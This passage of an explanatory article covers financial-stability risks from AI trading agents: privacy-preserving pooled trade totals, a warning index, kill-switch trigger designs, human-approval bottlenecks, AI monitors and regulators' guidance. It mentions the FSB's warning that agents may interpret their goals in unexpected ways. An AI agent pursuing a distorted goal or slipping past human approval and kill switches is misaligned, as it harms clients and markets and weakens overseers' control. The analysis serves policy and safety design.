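
Suppose clients of platform A sell $40 million of shares today, clients of B buy $10 million, and clients of C sell $25 million. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 70 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 15 for B and C, the platforms report:

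- A: −40 + 70 + 20 = 50
- B: 10 − 70 + 15 = −45
- C: −25 − 20 − 15 = −60

None of these reports reveals a platform's real total, but they add up to −55, the correct combined total for the three platforms. The platforms also add random noise, so nobody can work out one client's trades by comparing totals with and without that client.

The size of the pooled total shows how alike the agents' trades are. If 1,000 agents each buy or sell one unit independently, most trades cancel out and the typical imbalance between buys and sells is about 32 units. If the correlation between their trades is 0.5, the typical imbalance is about 707 units.

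The noise matters less when there are more clients. Under the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the typical error in estimating how many independent investors the agents amount to falls from 0.2% with 100,000 clients to 0.002% with ten million. With ten million clients, a trading cap based on the noisy total works as well as one based on exact data. With 100,000 clients and the strictest setting, the noise triggers the cap far too often, adding 23 percentage points to the share of days it is active.

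Kohli also proposes a warning index based on these totals:

index = Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ).

Here Y is a measure of price impact, σ is market volatility, s is how much agents' combined trading varies from day to day as a share of volume, and κ is the loop gain. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each of 240 simulated markets and used it to predict tail loss in the second half. In markets held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in log tail loss. The agents' market share explained 23%, and provider concentration explained none.

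The forecasts succeeded partly because the formula came from the same model that generated the markets. Leaving out the loop gain made no difference to the forecasts, probably because the gain was small in most of these markets, so the test doesn't show whether the index would warn of a runaway cascade. The average error was 39 basis points, large compared with a median tail loss of 87.

Daily totals would also arrive too late to help in a ten-minute crash. Platforms can report agents' trades only if they know which orders come from agents. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority.

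### A kill switch for AI trading

Breeden suggested exploring a market-wide kill switch that would stop all AI agents' trading at once, but it has no design yet. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has called for an AI kill switch. He may not have been referring to trading, because the term can also mean a way to shut down a dangerous AI model.

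The effect of the switch depends heavily on what triggers it. If it fires when the market falls by 5%, the law gives every agent the same threshold, even if their owners chose different ones. Agents with borrowed money would have a reason to sell at 4.9%, as they might before an exchange halt. Humans could still trade, so an owner who was watching could sell by hand while other owners' agents were frozen.

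If a switch is triggered only by evidence of a faulty AI model, someone would first have to find the fault, which could take much longer than the 2010 crash lasted. The switch also wouldn't be triggered in a cascade where no model is faulty.

A better trigger would be the agents' own net selling, since the switch would then not trip on days when they were buying. This is close to Kohli's cap, which has the added advantage of letting some sales through. The trigger would still need faster reporting than Kohli's daily totals, and probably a separate total for each stock, because agents might be net buyers overall while selling one stock heavily.

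A switch that stops all agents also stops those that would have bought. In the rough calculation based on Wang and Saxena's market, a freeze reduced the fall only if agents supplied less than about 40% of the buying. A switch could instead block only agents' sales, but this might discourage purchases too, because buyers have reason to offer less for something they may be unable to sell later. It also wouldn't stop a broker from liquidating the positions of an agent that trades with borrowed money.

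Breeden also asks whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. For example, an agent for a saver with no debts might avoid selling while the market is short of buyers. But if the price keeps falling, the saver loses more by waiting, so a broker would probably need the saver's consent.

### When thousands of agents ask for approval

Human approval is a popular safeguard, but it works much better for one unusual trade than for thousands at once. Suppose a broker has 20 people who each take two minutes to review an agent's order. If 4,000 requests arrive together, the last client waits six hours and 40 minutes, longer than the New York stock market's normal trading day. The reviewers could approve requests in batches, but then they would no longer be checking individual trades.

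Asking each owner avoids the queue, and the owners' different response times would spread out the sales. But some owners will be asleep or in a meeting, and an alert about a falling account may frighten others into selling. Purchases have to wait too, so the market could lose buyers during the minutes when they matter most.

The software also needs a rule for owners who don't answer. If it cancels the order after 15 minutes, the request works as a freeze. If it sells anyway, the request becomes a stop-loss with a 15-minute delay, and thousands of agents that asked in the same minute will also sell in the same minute. Asking owners in calm times what they would want after a 15% loss would reduce the number of urgent requests, although many might give the same answer.

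The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must ask for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). If many firms set the trigger at a 5% market fall, their agents will all stop and ask at the same time.

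Breeden said that relying on a human for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's draft advice on oversight. AI monitors could work through 4,000 requests quickly, but if many firms bought the same monitor, its judgement would become another input that their agents share.

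### Rules in force and proposals

Existing rules mostly apply to trading in general. US circuit breakers and price bands cover agents' orders like everyone else's. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately, and the UK kept this requirement when it left the EU. Such controls can stop one firm's runaway program. They are less useful against 4,000 stop-losses of 300 shares each, because every order is small, correct and within its owner's limits.

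International guidance on AI is newer and voluntary. In June 2026, FSB (2026) proposed a "menu" of 12 practices for financial institutions. These cover areas such as board oversight, data, performance and human supervision, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). FSB's draft lists market correlations as one of four AI-related vulnerabilities that could threaten financial stability, but FSB found little evidence that firms were using generative AI for fully autonomous trading.

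The final version, published on 15 October, calls for more intensive human oversight of riskier uses. It also drops a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The guidance covers how each firm manages its own AI, so a firm could follow it carefully and still have the same 15% drawdown limit as all its competitors. Kohli would go further and have supervisors treat the settings of client-protection rules as a financial stability issue.

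In the US, FINRA's suggestions about guardrails for agents are also guidance and leave the thresholds to firms. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk AI and is working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking. That needn't conflict with strict rules for trading agents, since an agent that can sell a client's whole portfolio is hard to describe as low-risk.

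The Bank of England has given the problem more public attention, though its work on correlated agents is still at the research stage. In its *Financial Stability in Focus* report on AI, the Bank warned that advanced trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and that the Bank rejected the charge and pointed to its tests of herding in sell-offs.

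By November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wanted safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority and independence, according to Business Quarter. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that committee member Jonathan Hall also warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity. The committee has identified open questions about who is liable, and who compensates customers, when an agent's transactions go wrong. Assigning clients different limits would raise a similar question, because a client who did worse because of their assigned limit could ask the broker to pay the difference.
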